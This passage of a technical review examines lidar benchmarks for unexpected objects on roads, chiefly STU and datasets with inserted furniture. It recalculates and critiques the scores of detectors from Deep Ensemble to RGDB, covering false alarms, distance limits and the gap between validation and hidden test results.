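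Finally, the team has to check that no object resembles anything in the training data. For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues looked through the "other-object" items in their training scans and the debris and pushable objects in nuScenes, and avoided anything similar. Anyone who trains on another dataset has to repeat the check.

Benchmarks differ on what counts as an unknown object. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026), a second real lidar benchmark released in October 2026, has 33 sequences that contain unknown objects. It counts anything outside the 19 known classes as an anomaly if it is on or right next to the road or pavement edge, and ignores permanent fixtures further away. Its anomalies include small bins and advertising signs, but the paper trains its detectors on SemanticKITTI, where bins and advertising posts appear under "other-object". Some of these anomalies would not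 qualify under STU's rules.

DriveOSS adds night, rain and snow, which STU lacks. However, 77% of the anomalous points in its test set come from clear-weather sequences, and the other conditions have only two sequences each, so the overall score is weak evidence of performance in bad weather. In the first results, the highest point AP is only 12.6, from a detector with an FPR95 of 100%.

### Putting furniture into real scans

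Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, chose a compromise between simulation and reality. They kept real scans from three public datasets and inserted artificial objects. Their objection to STU was that it has few anomalies in simple scenes, and that its 128-beam scans differ a lot from the data most detectors are trained on. The objects come from ModelNet, a collection of 3D computer models. Mosco and colleagues left out cars, people and anything too odd for a street, such as guitars, which left 29 types, mostly furniture and household goods. The procedure is as follows:

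1. **Placement:** The program covers the surface of a random model with points, rotates it, often shrinks it and sets it down within 50 metres of the car. The "single" version of each dataset uses only the road and puts one object in about 40% of the scans. The "multi" version also uses surfaces such as pavements where the labels distinguish them, and puts one to four objects in about 60%.
2. **Reprojection:** The program projects the scan and the object together onto a grid with one row per laser beam and 2,048 columns. Converting the grid back to 3D leaves the object with points only where a beam could have hit it.
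3. **Occlusion:** If several points land in the same grid cell, only the nearest survives. This removes the back of the object and whatever the object hides from the lidar.
4. **Intensity:** The program calculates how strongly each point reflects the laser.

The formula for the last step is:

intensity = ρ · max(0, −**n** · **r**) / *d*²

Here ρ is the reflectivity of the material, **n** the direction the surface faces, **r** the direction of the laser beam and *d* the distance. The returned light is strongest when the surface faces the sensor and drops to zero when it is edge-on. Mosco and colleagues set ρ by hand, for example 0.60 for a ceramic sink, 0.40 for a wooden desk and 0.25 for a bottle. They then adjust the values to the average intensity of the scan and add random noise. CARLA instead calculates intensity from distance alone.

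The table shows the three datasets and the point AP of two detectors. One is LIDO, a new detector that Mosco and colleagues present along with the data. The other is an ensemble of three copies of an ordinary segmentation network, and its anomaly score is the uncertainty of their averaged predictions.

| | nuScenes-OoD | SemanticPOSS-OoD | SemanticKITTI-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar beams | 32 | 40 | 64 |
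| Scans | 6,019 | 500 | 4,071 |
| Inserted objects, single / multi | 2,398 / 7,268 | 196 / 586 | 1,634 / 4,894 |
| Point AP of LIDO, single / multi | 6.8 / 10.5 | 4.0 / 5.9 | 10.6 / 9.4 |
| Point AP of the ensemble, single / multi | 18.3 / 23.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 | 6.2 / 12.0 |

With this method, all the known classes keep their labels, and a detector can train and test on scans from the same sensor, so a low score can't be blamed on a change of lidar. The method can also produce thousands of anomalies cheaply and without endangering anyone.

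The inserted objects are cleaner than real ones, though. Yan and colleagues point out that insertion cannot fully reproduce material-dependent reflections or the noise and sampling patterns of real measurements. For example, the formula gives a glass bottle a low intensity, but the procedure doesn't remove points whose echo would be too weak to register. On a real road, much of the laser light would pass through the glass, and the bottle might return only a few points or none.

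The grid can also make inserted objects too dense. Its 2,048 columns suit SemanticKITTI, whose scans have about 2,000 points per beam. Mosco and colleagues chose that width for all three datasets, partly to keep more anomaly points. Where the real sensor takes fewer measurements per turn, an inserted chair has more points than a real one would.

Some of the inserted object types may also appear in the original training data. Mosco and colleagues say that none do, but Nekrasov and colleagues found a small table and a potted plant among the "other-object" examples in SemanticKITTI, and the 29 inserted types include tables and flower pots.

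The program also draws objects separately for each scan, so a sofa can stand on the road in one scan and be gone a tenth of a second later. Researchers therefore can't use the data to test whether a detector detects an object early and keeps detecting it as the car approaches. The surrounding traffic doesn't react to the sofa either, whereas real drivers would brake or swerve.

It is also unclear whether a detector that does well on inserted objects will do well on real ones. On nuScenes-OoD, the ensemble's point AP is more than twice LIDO's. On STU's real objects, LIDO does better, scoring 15.0 on the test set against the ensemble's 5.2. Mosco and colleagues attribute LIDO's weaker result on nuScenes to the sparse lidar, which gives it fewer points to learn the known classes from. That may be right, but the two tests differ in the sensor, the streets and the objects. A fairer check would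 be to record a few real chairs and tables on a road, insert models of the same furniture into empty scans of that road from the same lidar, and compare the scores.

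## How was the STU lidar benchmark built, and how did the first detectors do on it?

Nekrasov and colleagues recorded STU (Spotting the Unexpected) from a single car with a 128-beam lidar that scans ten times a second. The car also has eight cameras, five with a 60-degree view and three with a 120-degree view, which cover the full circle around it. The benchmark has 70 sequences with anomalies and two without. One of the normal sequences is for training, and the other is for checking how well a model recognises the known classes.

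Of the 70 sequences, 19 form the validation set, which has 1,960 scans and public labels. The other 51, with 8,022 scans, form the test set, whose labels the organisers keep private. At ten scans a second, a validation sequence lasts about ten seconds on average and a test sequence about 16. The files have been available from a public server at RWTH Aachen University (2025) since March of that year.

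### Objects on a quiet road

Only two sequences show objects that were already lying on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. The crew staged the other 68 on roads with little traffic, driving at no more than 50 km/h. They mostly used household and leisure items, including chairs, ladders, brooms, pillows, yoga mats, stuffed animals and a surfboard. A sequence can contain up to nine objects. Some objects touch each other. A typical object is less than a metre high and returns fewer than 50 points on average over its sequence.

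The team checked the candidate objects against the training data, but some overlap remained. The staged objects include indoor rubbish bins and pots, and the "other-object" class in SemanticKITTI includes rubbish bins and small pots. The team also avoided anything similar to the debris in nuScenes, which left out some of the things that cars are known to meet on real roads.

### Three labels

Every lidar point has one of three labels: normal, anomaly or unlabelled. A model trained on SemanticKITTI produced a first version of the labels, which three annotators corrected. They were told to separate normal from anomalous points very carefully and leave doubtful ones unlabelled. Each scene took six hours, about four for the first pass and two for refinement. Unlabelled points don't affect a detector's score.

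Nekrasov and colleagues then compared the labels with the output of the first detectors, to find anything the annotators had missed. When the detectors reacted to "other-object" items, the team marked those items as unlabelled. This seems fair, since a rubbish bin at the roadside is neither a known class nor a new kind of object. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that such objects are unlikely to endanger the car. However, the errors of a few detectors therefore helped determine what the benchmark ignores. A later detector may lose points for reacting to an ambiguous object that these ones passed over.

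### Limits on what counts

The evaluation covers only points within 50 metres of the car and objects with at least five points. The annotators labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away, but SemanticKITTI has no labels beyond 50 metres, so a model trained on it never learned to classify more distant points. The five-point minimum is meant to exclude objects that nobody could reasonably expect a detector to find.

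A 50-metre limit is enough for a car at 50 km/h, which needs about 27 metres to stop. With the same reaction time and braking, a car at 100 km/h needs about 79 metres, so STU can't show whether a detector would find the bucket on the highway in time.

The limit applies in every direction, and anomalies lie both ahead of the car and behind it, so a point on a chair the car has already passed counts as much as a point on one it is about to hit. The evaluation treats every scan separately. Each object keeps one identity number throughout its sequence, so a tester could measure the distance at which a detector first finds it, but the benchmark's scores don't include this.

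### Panoptic Quality and Unknown Quality

For whole objects, STU uses Panoptic Quality (PQ), as PANIC does, and Unknown Quality (UQ), which Wong and colleagues introduced for their private lidar data. A prediction is a hit if it has an IoU above 0.5 with a labelled object, counted in lidar points. Both scores are products that share one factor, Segmentation Quality (SQ), the mean IoU of the hits:

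PQ = SQ × RQ, where Recognition Quality (RQ) = hits / (hits + ½ false alarms + ½ misses)

UQ = SQ × Recall Quality, where Recall Quality = hits / (hits + misses)

Nekrasov and colleagues report PQ alongside UQ because false alarms, which UQ ignores, matter to a car.

### Five simple detectors

No existing method fitted the task directly, so the team adapted five from image research. All of them use Mask4Former-3D, a lidar network built like Mask2Former. It processes one scan at a time, although STU's sequences would allow more. Max Logit and RbA work as in the image tests, and Deep Ensemble is the combination of three networks that Mosco and colleagues also ran on their inserted furniture. The other two are:

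- MC Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network's final stage and runs that stage 50 times. Points on which the runs disagree get a high score.
- Void Classifier treats the unlabelled points in the training scans as an extra class and uses that class as its anomaly detector.

These are the results on the hidden test set. The last column, the number of false alarms per labelled object, is calculated from the published results as 2 × Recall Quality / RQ − Recall Quality − 1.

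| | AuROC | FPR95 (%) | Point AP | UQ | PQ | False objects per labelled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 | 14.16 | 8.81 | 2.0 |
| Void Classifier | 85.99 | 78.60 | 3.92 | 14.89 | 6.91 | 3.1 |
| Max Logit | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 | 21.71 | 1.77 | 23 |
| RbA | 66.38 | 100.0 | 0.81 | 20.02 | 2.69 | 14 |
| MC Dropout | 61.51 | 82.37 | 0.11 | 2.14 | 1.86 | 1.3 |

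Deep Ensemble has the best point AP and FPR95, but both are poor. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, it flags 58% of the normal ones. In a scan like those in the validation set, with about 99,000 scored points, it would flag about 57,000 normal points and 43 anomalous ones. MC Dropout is close to chance. Random guessing would get a point AP of about 0.08%, because anomalies make up 0.03% of all points in STU and normal points 36.9%.

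RbA's FPR95 of 100% probably means that at least one in twenty anomalous points has the lowest possible score because the model assigns it entirely to a known-class mask. No threshold can flag such a point without also flagging all the normal points.

### High UQ, low PQ

Max Logit has the best UQ but the worst PQ, and Deep Ensemble has the best PQ. If a test set had 100 labelled objects, Max Logit would find about 26 of them and Deep Ensemble about 17. Their outlines are about equally good, with an SQ of 83% for Max Logit and 84% for Deep Ensemble. But Max Logit would also report about 2,300 objects that don't exist, against about 200 for Deep Ensemble. These false alarms lower Max Logit's PQ but don't affect its UQ.

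Nekrasov and colleagues describe PQ as the geometric mean of SQ and RQ, but their formula multiplies the two, and their results match the formula. For Deep Ensemble, 84.49% × 10.43% gives the reported 8.81%, whereas the geometric mean would be 29.7%. The detectors rank the same either way, but scores recalculated from the description would be much higher.

The number of false alarms per scan can be estimated from the number of labelled objects. In Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, the best detector finds 1,531 labelled objects in the validation set, or 65.7%, so the set must contain about 2,300, or 1.2 per scan. If the test set is similar, Max Logit reports about 27 nonexistent objects per scan, at ten scans a second. Even Deep Ensemble reports two or three per scan, which is far too many for a car that has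 to decide whether to brake.

Deep Ensemble would also be too slow to keep up with the lidar, which produces a new scan every 0.1 seconds. Mosco and colleagues found that the ensemble's three networks take 2.6 seconds per STU scan on a professional graphics card when run one after another, and 0.9 seconds when run in parallel.

### Results on the validation set

On the validation set, Deep Ensemble's point AP is slightly higher, at 6.94, and its PQ is 7.27. Void Classifier's PQ is almost the same, at 7.30, although Deep Ensemble leads on the test set.

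It is not entirely clear which sequences these validation scores cover. The paper assigns 19 sequences to the validation set, but Nekrasov and colleagues write in the supplement that they evaluated three. That statement may be left over from an earlier draft. If it is correct, later papers that list these scores next to their own results on all 19 sequences are comparing results on different data.

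The supplement also breaks the results down by distance. Deep Ensemble's point AP is 7.63 within 10 metres, 8.49 from 10 to 20 metres, 3.42 from 20 to 30, 0.38 from 30 to 40 and 0.03 from 40 to 50. Part of this decline comes from the measure, as with pixel AP on SOS, but even the best baseline is already weak at the 27-metre stopping distance.

Object size also affected the results. Nekrasov and colleagues grouped the sequences by the number of points an object returns per metre of height. Deep Ensemble's mean AP was 14.35 for the densest objects, 4.30 for the middle group and 2.50 for the sparsest. They report that performance on some sequences with large objects is similar to that of image methods.

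### Why the image methods transferred badly

In one example, the network labels a chair on the road "other-vehicle" with high confidence. Max Logit can't flag the chair because it relies on the network's confidence being low. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, the network often mistakes large unknown objects for pedestrians or vehicles, partly because they stand where pedestrians and vehicles usually appear. The lidar also gives the network little besides a rough shape to tell a chair from the classes it was trained on.

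Deep Ensemble can still detect some of these cases. Each of its three networks may be confident, but if one classifies the chair as a vehicle and another as a person, their average is uncertain. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute its lower FPR95 to this disagreement. In image tests, by contrast, the simple Max Logit does better than an ensemble.

The known classes also differ greatly in how many points they have. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* that vegetation alone accounts for more than a quarter of SemanticKITTI's points, while people, bicycles and traffic signs often make up less than 1% each. A network tends to be less certain about classes that are rare in its training data, so an anomaly score that treats all classes alike can mistake an ordinary but rare object for an unknown one. In the paper's forest scenes,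 Max Logit and RbA both flag tree trunks as anomalies.

Developers also can't simply train lidar detectors on pasted objects, as they do with many image detectors. Li and colleagues explained in 2025 that an object pasted into a lidar scan has the wrong density and leaves broken edges, so a detector can learn to recognise those flaws instead of unfamiliar shapes.

Void Classifier avoids pasting, but the unlabelled points it learns from are mostly repetitive things such as bins, parking meters and lamps. It learns to recognise those, and little in its training would make it react to a ladder. It has the second-best point AP in the table above, but it recognises ordinary traffic too poorly to be of much use in a car. On STU's normal validation sequence, its PQ averaged over the known classes is 27.0, against 52.7 for the same network without the extra class. For cars alone, adding that class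 lowers PQ from 81.0 to 23.9.

Nekrasov and colleagues also tried removing the ground from the scans, a step also used in building CODA. The method they used worked well at short range. At longer distances and on uneven roads, it often classified objects as ground or left patches of ground behind, and they found it very difficult to adjust to different terrain.

### The same road through the front camera

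A control experiment suggests that the sensor data were not the only problem. Nekrasov and colleagues ran four image detectors on front-camera images and scored them on the lidar points within the camera's view. The original image version of RbA had the best point AP, 37.12, while the lidar version had 1.64 on the validation set. The two scores cover different points, so the ratio between them means little, but the choice of points is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

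The image detectors also had many false alarms, with FPR95 values from 62% to 78%. Some of these come from differences in the labels. SemanticKITTI treats parking areas and the backs of traffic signs as normal, but Cityscapes leaves them unlabelled, so a detector trained on Cityscapes isn't taught that they are normal. Small errors in matching lidar points to pixels cause additional false alarms at the edges of the image.

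Despite these results, STU scores detectors on lidar points, because a planner needs to know how far away an object is. It also includes camera data for methods that combine both sensors.

### Objections to the design

Mosco and colleagues criticise STU for having few anomalies in simple scenes. The 2,300 labelled objects in the validation set count the same object many times, since one chair can appear in a hundred consecutive scans. Each sequence has at most nine objects, so no more than 171 are distinct, and probably far fewer. Comparisons between detectors may therefore depend heavily on a few objects. Scans without any anomaly are still useful because they show whether a detector raises false alarms on an ordinary road. In a sample of 500 STU scans that Jiang and colleagues used, 287 contain no anomaly.

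The scenes are simple partly because the crew cleared the road whenever a vehicle approached. The staged sequences therefore contain little moving traffic near the anomalies and rarely test whether a detector can find an object partly hidden by a passing vehicle. The 51 test sequences also come from only six streets. Nekrasov and colleagues preferred real recordings to simulation because simulated and edited data lack realistic sensor behaviour and object sizes.

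Mosco and colleagues also object to the mismatch between STU's 128 lidar beams and SemanticKITTI's 64. Nekrasov and colleagues consider the difference small and included their own normal training sequence to reduce it further, but their results suggest it is not small. When trained on SemanticKITTI alone, Mask4Former-3D has a PQ of 61.9 on that dataset's known classes and 42.8 on STU's. Adding Panoptic-CUDAL and the STU sequence to the training data raises the STU figure to 52.7. Mosco and colleagues found a larger gap with another network, whose average IoU over the known classes was 65.0 on SemanticKITTI scans and 36.8 on STU.

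The two datasets differ in their streets as well as in their number of lidar beams. But some of the false alarms on STU probably come from normal surfaces that the network doesn't recognise, rather than from a weakness in the anomaly score. Nekrasov and colleagues chose the dense lidar because they wanted a sensor like those on modern self-driving cars.

Mosco and colleagues also object that the labels don't include categories. Unlike in PANIC, a tester can't compare results for ladders and pillows without adding labels. The scans with anomalies also have no labels for the known classes, so a tester can't use them to measure how well a detector recognises cars.

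The choice of objects may be STU's most important limitation, as in other staged tests. A real load lost from a truck may be larger, broken or spread over several lanes. Scores on STU, including the point AP of 90.03 that Jiang and colleagues reported on the validation set in November 2026, mainly measure how well a detector finds intact household objects on quiet roads.

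## How did lidar scores rise so fast, and what do they show?

Deep Ensemble, the best of STU's original baselines, had a point AP of 6.94 on the validation set. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported 90.03 for RGDB, a detector that learns what normal scans look like and checks new scans against that. The table shows the main steps in between. Two of the detectors appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR and one at the machine learning conference ICML.

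The last three columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming about 98,900 normal points per scan and about 2,330 labelled objects in the whole set. An object is counted once for each scan that shows it.

| | Published | Point AP | FPR95 (%) | Normal points flagged per scan, to catch 95% of anomalous ones | Objects found | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | 2025 | 6.94 | 37.34 | 36,900 | 410 | 6,300 |
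| REL | November 2025 | 10.68 | 9.60 | 9,500 | 1,150 | 13,600 |
| LIDO | CVPR 2026 | 27.53 | 34.86 | 34,500 | 740 | 2,200 |
| NDP | CVPR 2026 | 74.24 | 1.43 | 1,400 | 1,180 | 1,000 |
| COVAL | ICML 2026 | 89.00 | 0.13 | 130 | 1,580 | 550 |
| RGDB | November 2026 | 90.03 | 0.08 | 79 | 1,531 | 331 |

REL and NDP found almost the same number of objects, but REL produced about 13 times as many false alarms. Much of the rise in AP therefore came from fewer false alarms. COVAL found slightly more objects than RGDB, although RGDB has the higher AP.

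### Anomalies made from road points

For REL (Relative Energy Learning), Li and colleagues at the University of Melbourne avoided pasted objects and made artificial anomalies from the scan itself. Their procedure, Point Raise, has four steps:

1. It picks a random road point and all the points within 25 to 75 cm of it.
2. It pulls these points towards the lidar, the farther ones more strongly, so that the flat patch becomes compact.
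3. It lifts each point by a random height between 25 and 75 cm.
4. It labels the result as an anomaly.

REL uses the same network as the 2025 baselines, Mask4Former-3D, with a small extra branch. For each point, the branch produces one positive and one negative number per known class. The positive numbers are evidence that the point belongs to a known class, and the negative ones are evidence that it belongs to none. The anomaly score is the energy gap between the two groups:

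REL score = log (Σ exp(negative numbers) / Σ exp(positive numbers))

The score is 0 when both sums are equal and −1.4 when the negative sum is a quarter of the positive one. Training pushes normal points below zero and raised points above it. Raised points are rare, so training weights each one 100 times as heavily as a normal point.

The raised points contributed most of REL's AP. When Li and colleagues trained on the unlabelled points in the scans instead, AP fell from 10.68 to 1.52. When they kept the raised points but replaced the energy gap with an older energy formula, AP fell only to 9.81. However, FPR95 rose from 9.60% to 25.07%.

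### Class prototypes

Mosco and colleagues trained LIDO only on SemanticKITTI, without artificial anomalies or scans from STU's lidar. During training, LIDO computes a prototype for each known class by averaging the network's features over all correctly classified points of that class, weighted by confidence. Training pulls each point's features towards the prototype of its class, pushes the averages of different classes apart, and makes the feature vectors of known points long. An unknown object should then have a short vector that resembles none of the prototypes.

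LIDO's anomaly score is the average of two parts:

part 1 = (1 − highest similarity to any prototype) × entropy of the class probabilities

part 2 = 1 − (squared length of the feature vector / 5), or 0 if this is negative

The first part alone has an AP of 14.82 and the second alone has 16.67, but together they reach 27.53. The ordinary version of the same network, scored with Max Logit, gets 0.97. The two parts seem to make different mistakes, so few normal points get a high score from both.

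But LIDO's FPR95 is nearly as bad as Deep Ensemble's. LIDO ranks the clearest anomalies high but ranks many others among the road points. *ReinSeg*, which extends LIDO with camera images, reports that 67.5 million normal points are flagged at 95% recall, and 65.5 million of them are road surface.

### Smoother bumps and a learned weight

The largest jump came with NDP (Neural Distribution Prior), the next detector from Li and colleagues. It corrects for the network's tendency to be less certain about classes that are rare in its training data.

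To do this, NDP learns a small table that describes the typical patterns in the network's class outputs. It compares each point's outputs with this table, computes a weight of at least 1, and multiplies the anomaly score by it. Before weighting, the score is:

log ((Σ exp(positive) + Σ exp(negative)) / Σ exp(positive))

If R is the ratio of the negative sum to the positive sum, this score is log(1 + R) and REL's is log R. Both increase with R, so for identical network outputs they rank all points in the same order and have the same AP. But NDP without the learned weight still reaches an AP of 58.69, more than five times REL's, so the difference must come from how Li and colleagues trained the network.

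The most obvious change is in the artificial anomalies. NDP's procedure, Perlin Raise, takes a patch of road with a radius of 75 to 150 cm and assigns its points values from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. It selects the 30% of points with the highest values, lifts them by up to 40 cm and keeps the largest connected cluster. This produces a continuous surface, like that of a real object, whereas Point Raise produces a loose cloud because it gives every point its own random height.

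Li and colleagues also increased the weight of the artificial anomalies from 100 to 10,000. They didn't try Point Raise in the new setup, so how much each change contributed is unclear. Their other experiments show how much the choice of training examples matters:

| Training examples for anomalies | Learned weight | Point AP | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled points | yes | 2.09 | 22.51 |
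| Unlabelled and raised points, treated alike | yes | 11.03 | 8.28 |
| Raised points only | yes | 67.10 | 1.92 |
| Raised points, plus unlabelled points with a softer target | no | 58.69 | 3.02 |
| Raised points, plus unlabelled points with a softer target | yes | 74.24 | 1.43 |

Treating unlabelled points as certain anomalies greatly reduces performance, as it does with Void Classifier, because these points vary so little. The softer target sets only a high score for them, and raises AP by about seven percentage points over using raised points alone. The learned weight adds about 16 percentage points. A simpler correction based on how often each class occurs lowered the AP of a related score from 56.88 to 23.87.

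Anomaly training also barely lowers NDP's performance on ordinary traffic. On STU's normal validation sequence, its average PQ over the known classes is 52.4, compared with 52.7 without that training.

### The gap behind an object

An object also leaves a gap in a lidar scan, because the laser pulses that hit it never reach the road behind it. If the lidar is 1.8 m above the road and a box half a metre high stands 10 m away, the ground directly behind the box has no points until 13.8 m from the lidar. This gap can reveal the box even when the few points on it could belong to a low bush.

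*Counterfactual Occlusion-Aware Learning via Visibility Intervention for LiDAR Anomaly Detection* (2026) introduces COVAL, a method that uses these gaps. The COVAL team builds artificial anomalies that obey the sensor's physics and generates pairs of scans with the same scene geometry but different occlusion. One training objective teaches the network to reconstruct the regions that an object hides. The other keeps the network's features stable when visibility changes, so that an ordinary gap behind a parked car isn't enough for it to treat the road as anomalous.

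The AP of 89.00 and FPR95 of 0.13% don't show how much of the gain came from this paired training. Perlin Raise lifts road points without hiding anything behind them, a simplification that Li and colleagues say future work might remove. More realistic artificial objects might have produced a similar gain without the pairs. RGDB weakly supports this, because it also trains on objects that hide what is behind them and reaches a similar AP without COVAL's pairs.

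### Reconstructing normal features

RGDB (Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch learning) has two branches that share a network already trained with LIDO's method. The first, SRR, is trained to rebuild the features of normal points from six learned patterns. It should rebuild the features of a piece of road well and those of a yoga mat badly, so a high reconstruction error is evidence of an anomaly.

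The size of the error alone is a crude measure, because some normal points are also hard to rebuild. SRR therefore learns which errors usually occur together. With *r* as the list of a point's errors, μ as their average on normal points and Σ as their covariance matrix, which records how errors vary together, the score is:

score = (*r* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*r* − μ)

The real version adds a small constant to Σ for stability. Suppose there are only two errors, and on normal points each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. A point with errors of 1 and 1 gets a score of 1.05, because the two usually rise together. A point with errors of 1 and −1 gets 20, although its errors are just as large.

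Jiang and colleagues added the parts of SRR's score one at a time:

| Scoring | Point AP | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 68.87 | 9.84 |
| With the covariance formula | 76.10 | 1.94 |
| With up to four earlier scans | 83.59 | 0.85 |
| With neighbouring points | 83.99 | 0.70 |
| With a check of each point against its surroundings | 84.50 | 0.70 |
| With corrections for surfaces | 85.13 | 0.69 |

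Using earlier scans raises the score by 7.49 points. SRR uses the car's recorded position to line them up with the current scan, then averages the scores of lidar points that lie in the same place. This smooths out random fluctuations, and since it uses only past scans, a car could do it while driving. The benefit is probably greatest for objects that stand still, because a dog crossing the road would be somewhere else in each scan and its points would have fewer matches.

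The second branch, SCAD, learns to tell artificial anomalies from normal points, taking into account what kind of surface each point seems to belong to. Its score includes a learned correction for every known class:

score = *u* + log Σ (probability of class *k* × exp(correction for class *k*)) + *c*

Here *u* is a first estimate and *c* is a small adjustment modelled on NDP's learned weight. If *u* and *c* are 0 and the correction is +2 for road and −2 for vegetation, a bump that the network considers 90% road and 10% vegetation scores 1.9. With the probabilities reversed, it scores −0.15. The same bump is therefore rated as more suspicious on the road than in a hedge, where it is normal.

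During training, SRR's results direct SCAD towards the points that SRR gets wrong. Combining the two trained branches gives an AP of 88.47, and increasing the scores of points that form a complete object raises it to 90.03.

The two branches find somewhat different objects. Jiang and colleagues also trained them separately and set both to flag 0.1% of normal points. SCAD flagged no points on 678 objects, and SRR flagged at least one point on 249 of these. SRR flagged no points on 497 objects, and SCAD flagged at least one on 68 of these. Neither branch flagged any points on the other 429.

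Jiang and colleagues used 449 normal scans to make 882 examples of artificial anomalies with Perlin Raise and another 882 with boxes, cylinders, ellipsoids and random solids. To insert a solid, they move the points behind it forward along the laser beams until they lie on its surface, which leaves a realistic gap behind it. They don't report results for either kind alone, so it is unknown how much the solids contribute.

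### Normal scans from the same car

Except for LIDO, all the detectors in the table that appeared after Deep Ensemble were trained on normal scans recorded by STU's own car. Training on such scans helps, but it can't explain the whole rise, because REL used them and still scored lower than LIDO.

*ReinSeg*, from Tianjin University, comes closest to measuring the effect of training on STU's normal scans separately. It retrained LIDO on those scans and then scored it without any images. AP rose only from 27.54 to 30.02, but FPR95 fell from 34.85% to 12.87%, or from 67.5 million false points to 24.9 million. The retraining also used camera data and artificial outliers, so part of the improvement may come from those. Still, one would expect fewer false alarms after retraining, because LIDO had not been trained on road surface as STU's 128-beam lidar records it.

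The scans apparently don't need class labels for this purpose, since SRR on its own has an AP of 85.13 without any class labels from STU. This helps developers, because recording ordinary drives with their own sensor is much cheaper than labeling them. They would only have to make sure that the recordings contain no unknown objects.

### Adding the cameras

ReinSeg divides the ground around the car into 25 cm squares. For each square that contains lidar points, the network searches all eight camera images for relevant content and uses it to adjust the features of those points. The adjustment can't exceed 10% of the length of a point's feature vector. LIDO's unchanged formula then computes the anomaly score. Without the 10% limit, AP fell to 18.43.

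With the cameras, AP rose from 30.02 to 35.67, and scores improved on 16 of the 19 validation sequences. The whole system takes 46 milliseconds per scan, less than half the time between two scans.

Most of ReinSeg's 5.65-point gain in AP seems to come from further training on STU's normal scans. The ReinSeg team attributes the gain to what the cameras record in each scene, but the control experiments suggest that this explains less than half of it. The same added layers reached an AP of 32.99 without any image. When the team gave the finished system images taken at least 25 metres away on the same drive, AP fell by only 0.7 points, to 34.96. With all cameras blacked out, AP was still at least 33.5, so at least 3.5 points of the gain remained.

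ReinSeg therefore gives little evidence of how much cameras could add. Its results table compares it with LIDO and REL but leaves out NDP, which reaches twice ReinSeg's AP using only lidar. It is unclear whether cameras would help a detector as strong as NDP or RGDB. They might help most with distant objects, which return few laser points.

### What an AP of 90 means in a single scan

About one in 2,200 scored points in the validation set is anomalous, so random guessing would get an AP of about 0.05, and an AP of 90 means the detector ranks points very well. RGDB's FPR95 of 0.08% still leaves many false positives, because 0.08% of 193.8 million normal points is about 155,000. That is 79 false points per scan, against 45 anomalous points, of which the detector catches about 42. At this threshold, only about one flagged point in three belongs to an unknown object.

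The two scores are compatible because AP covers all thresholds. For an AP of 90, precision must average at least 93% over the first 95% of the anomalous points. Precision must therefore drop steeply towards the end, where RGDB reaches the hardest points. A car's developers could set a stricter threshold and get far fewer false points if they accepted missing some of the hardest ones.

The location of false points also matters. A few extra points at the foot of a real chair are harmless, but a cluster of 79 on an empty road could make the car brake. Jiang and colleagues counted the false points in 287 scans without any anomaly, again for each branch separately and with 0.1% of normal points flagged overall. SRR flagged 77 points per scan and SCAD flagged 101. When the branches are tested separately, false points are therefore about as common in scans without an anomaly as in other scans.

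### Which objects RGDB finds

RGDB matched 1,531 labelled objects, which is 65.71% of them. The total must therefore be about 2,330, and about 799 had no match. RGDB also reported 331 objects that matched nothing. The recognition score (RQ), which is one factor of PQ, follows from these counts:

RQ = 1,531 / (1,531 + ½ × 331 + ½ × 799) = 1,531 / 2,096 = 73.04%

Multiplying this by the mean overlap of 82.86% gives the published PQ of 60.52%. The 799 misses include objects that RGDB partly detected. If an object has ten points and the detector marks only four of them, the IoU is 0.4, and the evaluation counts both a miss and a false alarm.

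The 331 false objects average one for every six scans, or 1.7 per second at ten scans a second. Some may be fragments of real objects. The count could also come from a few things by the roadside that RGDB flagged for several seconds each, or from hundreds of brief errors. Tracking software could filter out brief errors by waiting for a second or third detection, but it could not filter out persistent ones this way.

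The scores also don't show at what distance RGDB finds an object. Suppose the car drives towards a box at a constant speed and the evaluation counts the box's points from 50 m down to 2.5 m, the nearest distance that ReinSeg scored. The number of points falls with the square of the distance, so only about 4.5% of the box's points come from beyond 27 m, the stopping distance at 50 km/h. A detector that marked the box perfectly within 27 m and ignored it beyond that would have a point AP of at least 95 and an FPR95 of zero.

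Counting objects is a better check, because a distant box counts as much as a near one. About 48% of the scans in this approach are from beyond 27 m, so a detector limited to 27 m would find the box in only 52% of them. RGDB's 66% suggests that it detects objects beyond 27 m, but the evaluation skips objects with fewer than five points, which removes many distant ones. *Spotting the Unexpected* (2025) reports that the earlier baselines were close to useless beyond 40 m. Jiang and colleagues don't report results by distance.

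### Validation and hidden test results

All the results so far come from the validation set, whose labels are public. Three of the newer detectors also have published results on the hidden test set. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the validation result first and the hidden test result second.

| | Point AP | FPR95 (%) | Objects found (%) | False objects per labelled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
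| Max Logit | 2.02 / 0.95 | 68.76 / 81.49 | 26.6 / 26.1 | 25 / 23 |
| Deep Ensemble | 6.94 / 5.17 | 37.34 / 58.05 | 17.7 / 16.8 | 2.7 / 2.0 |
| REL | 10.68 / 10.17 | 9.60 / 21.69 | 49.3 / 34.0 | 5.8 / 4.5 |
| LIDO | 27.53 / 14.99 | 34.86 / 34.29 | 31.9 / – | 0.9 / – |
| NDP | 74.24 / 61.31 | 1.43 / 3.30 | 50.5 / 25.6 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

The progress is real, because NDP's AP on the hidden test set is still almost 12 times Deep Ensemble's. But the share of objects NDP finds there is only half its share on the validation set. On the hidden test set, it finds a slightly smaller share than Max Logit, though with far fewer false alarms.

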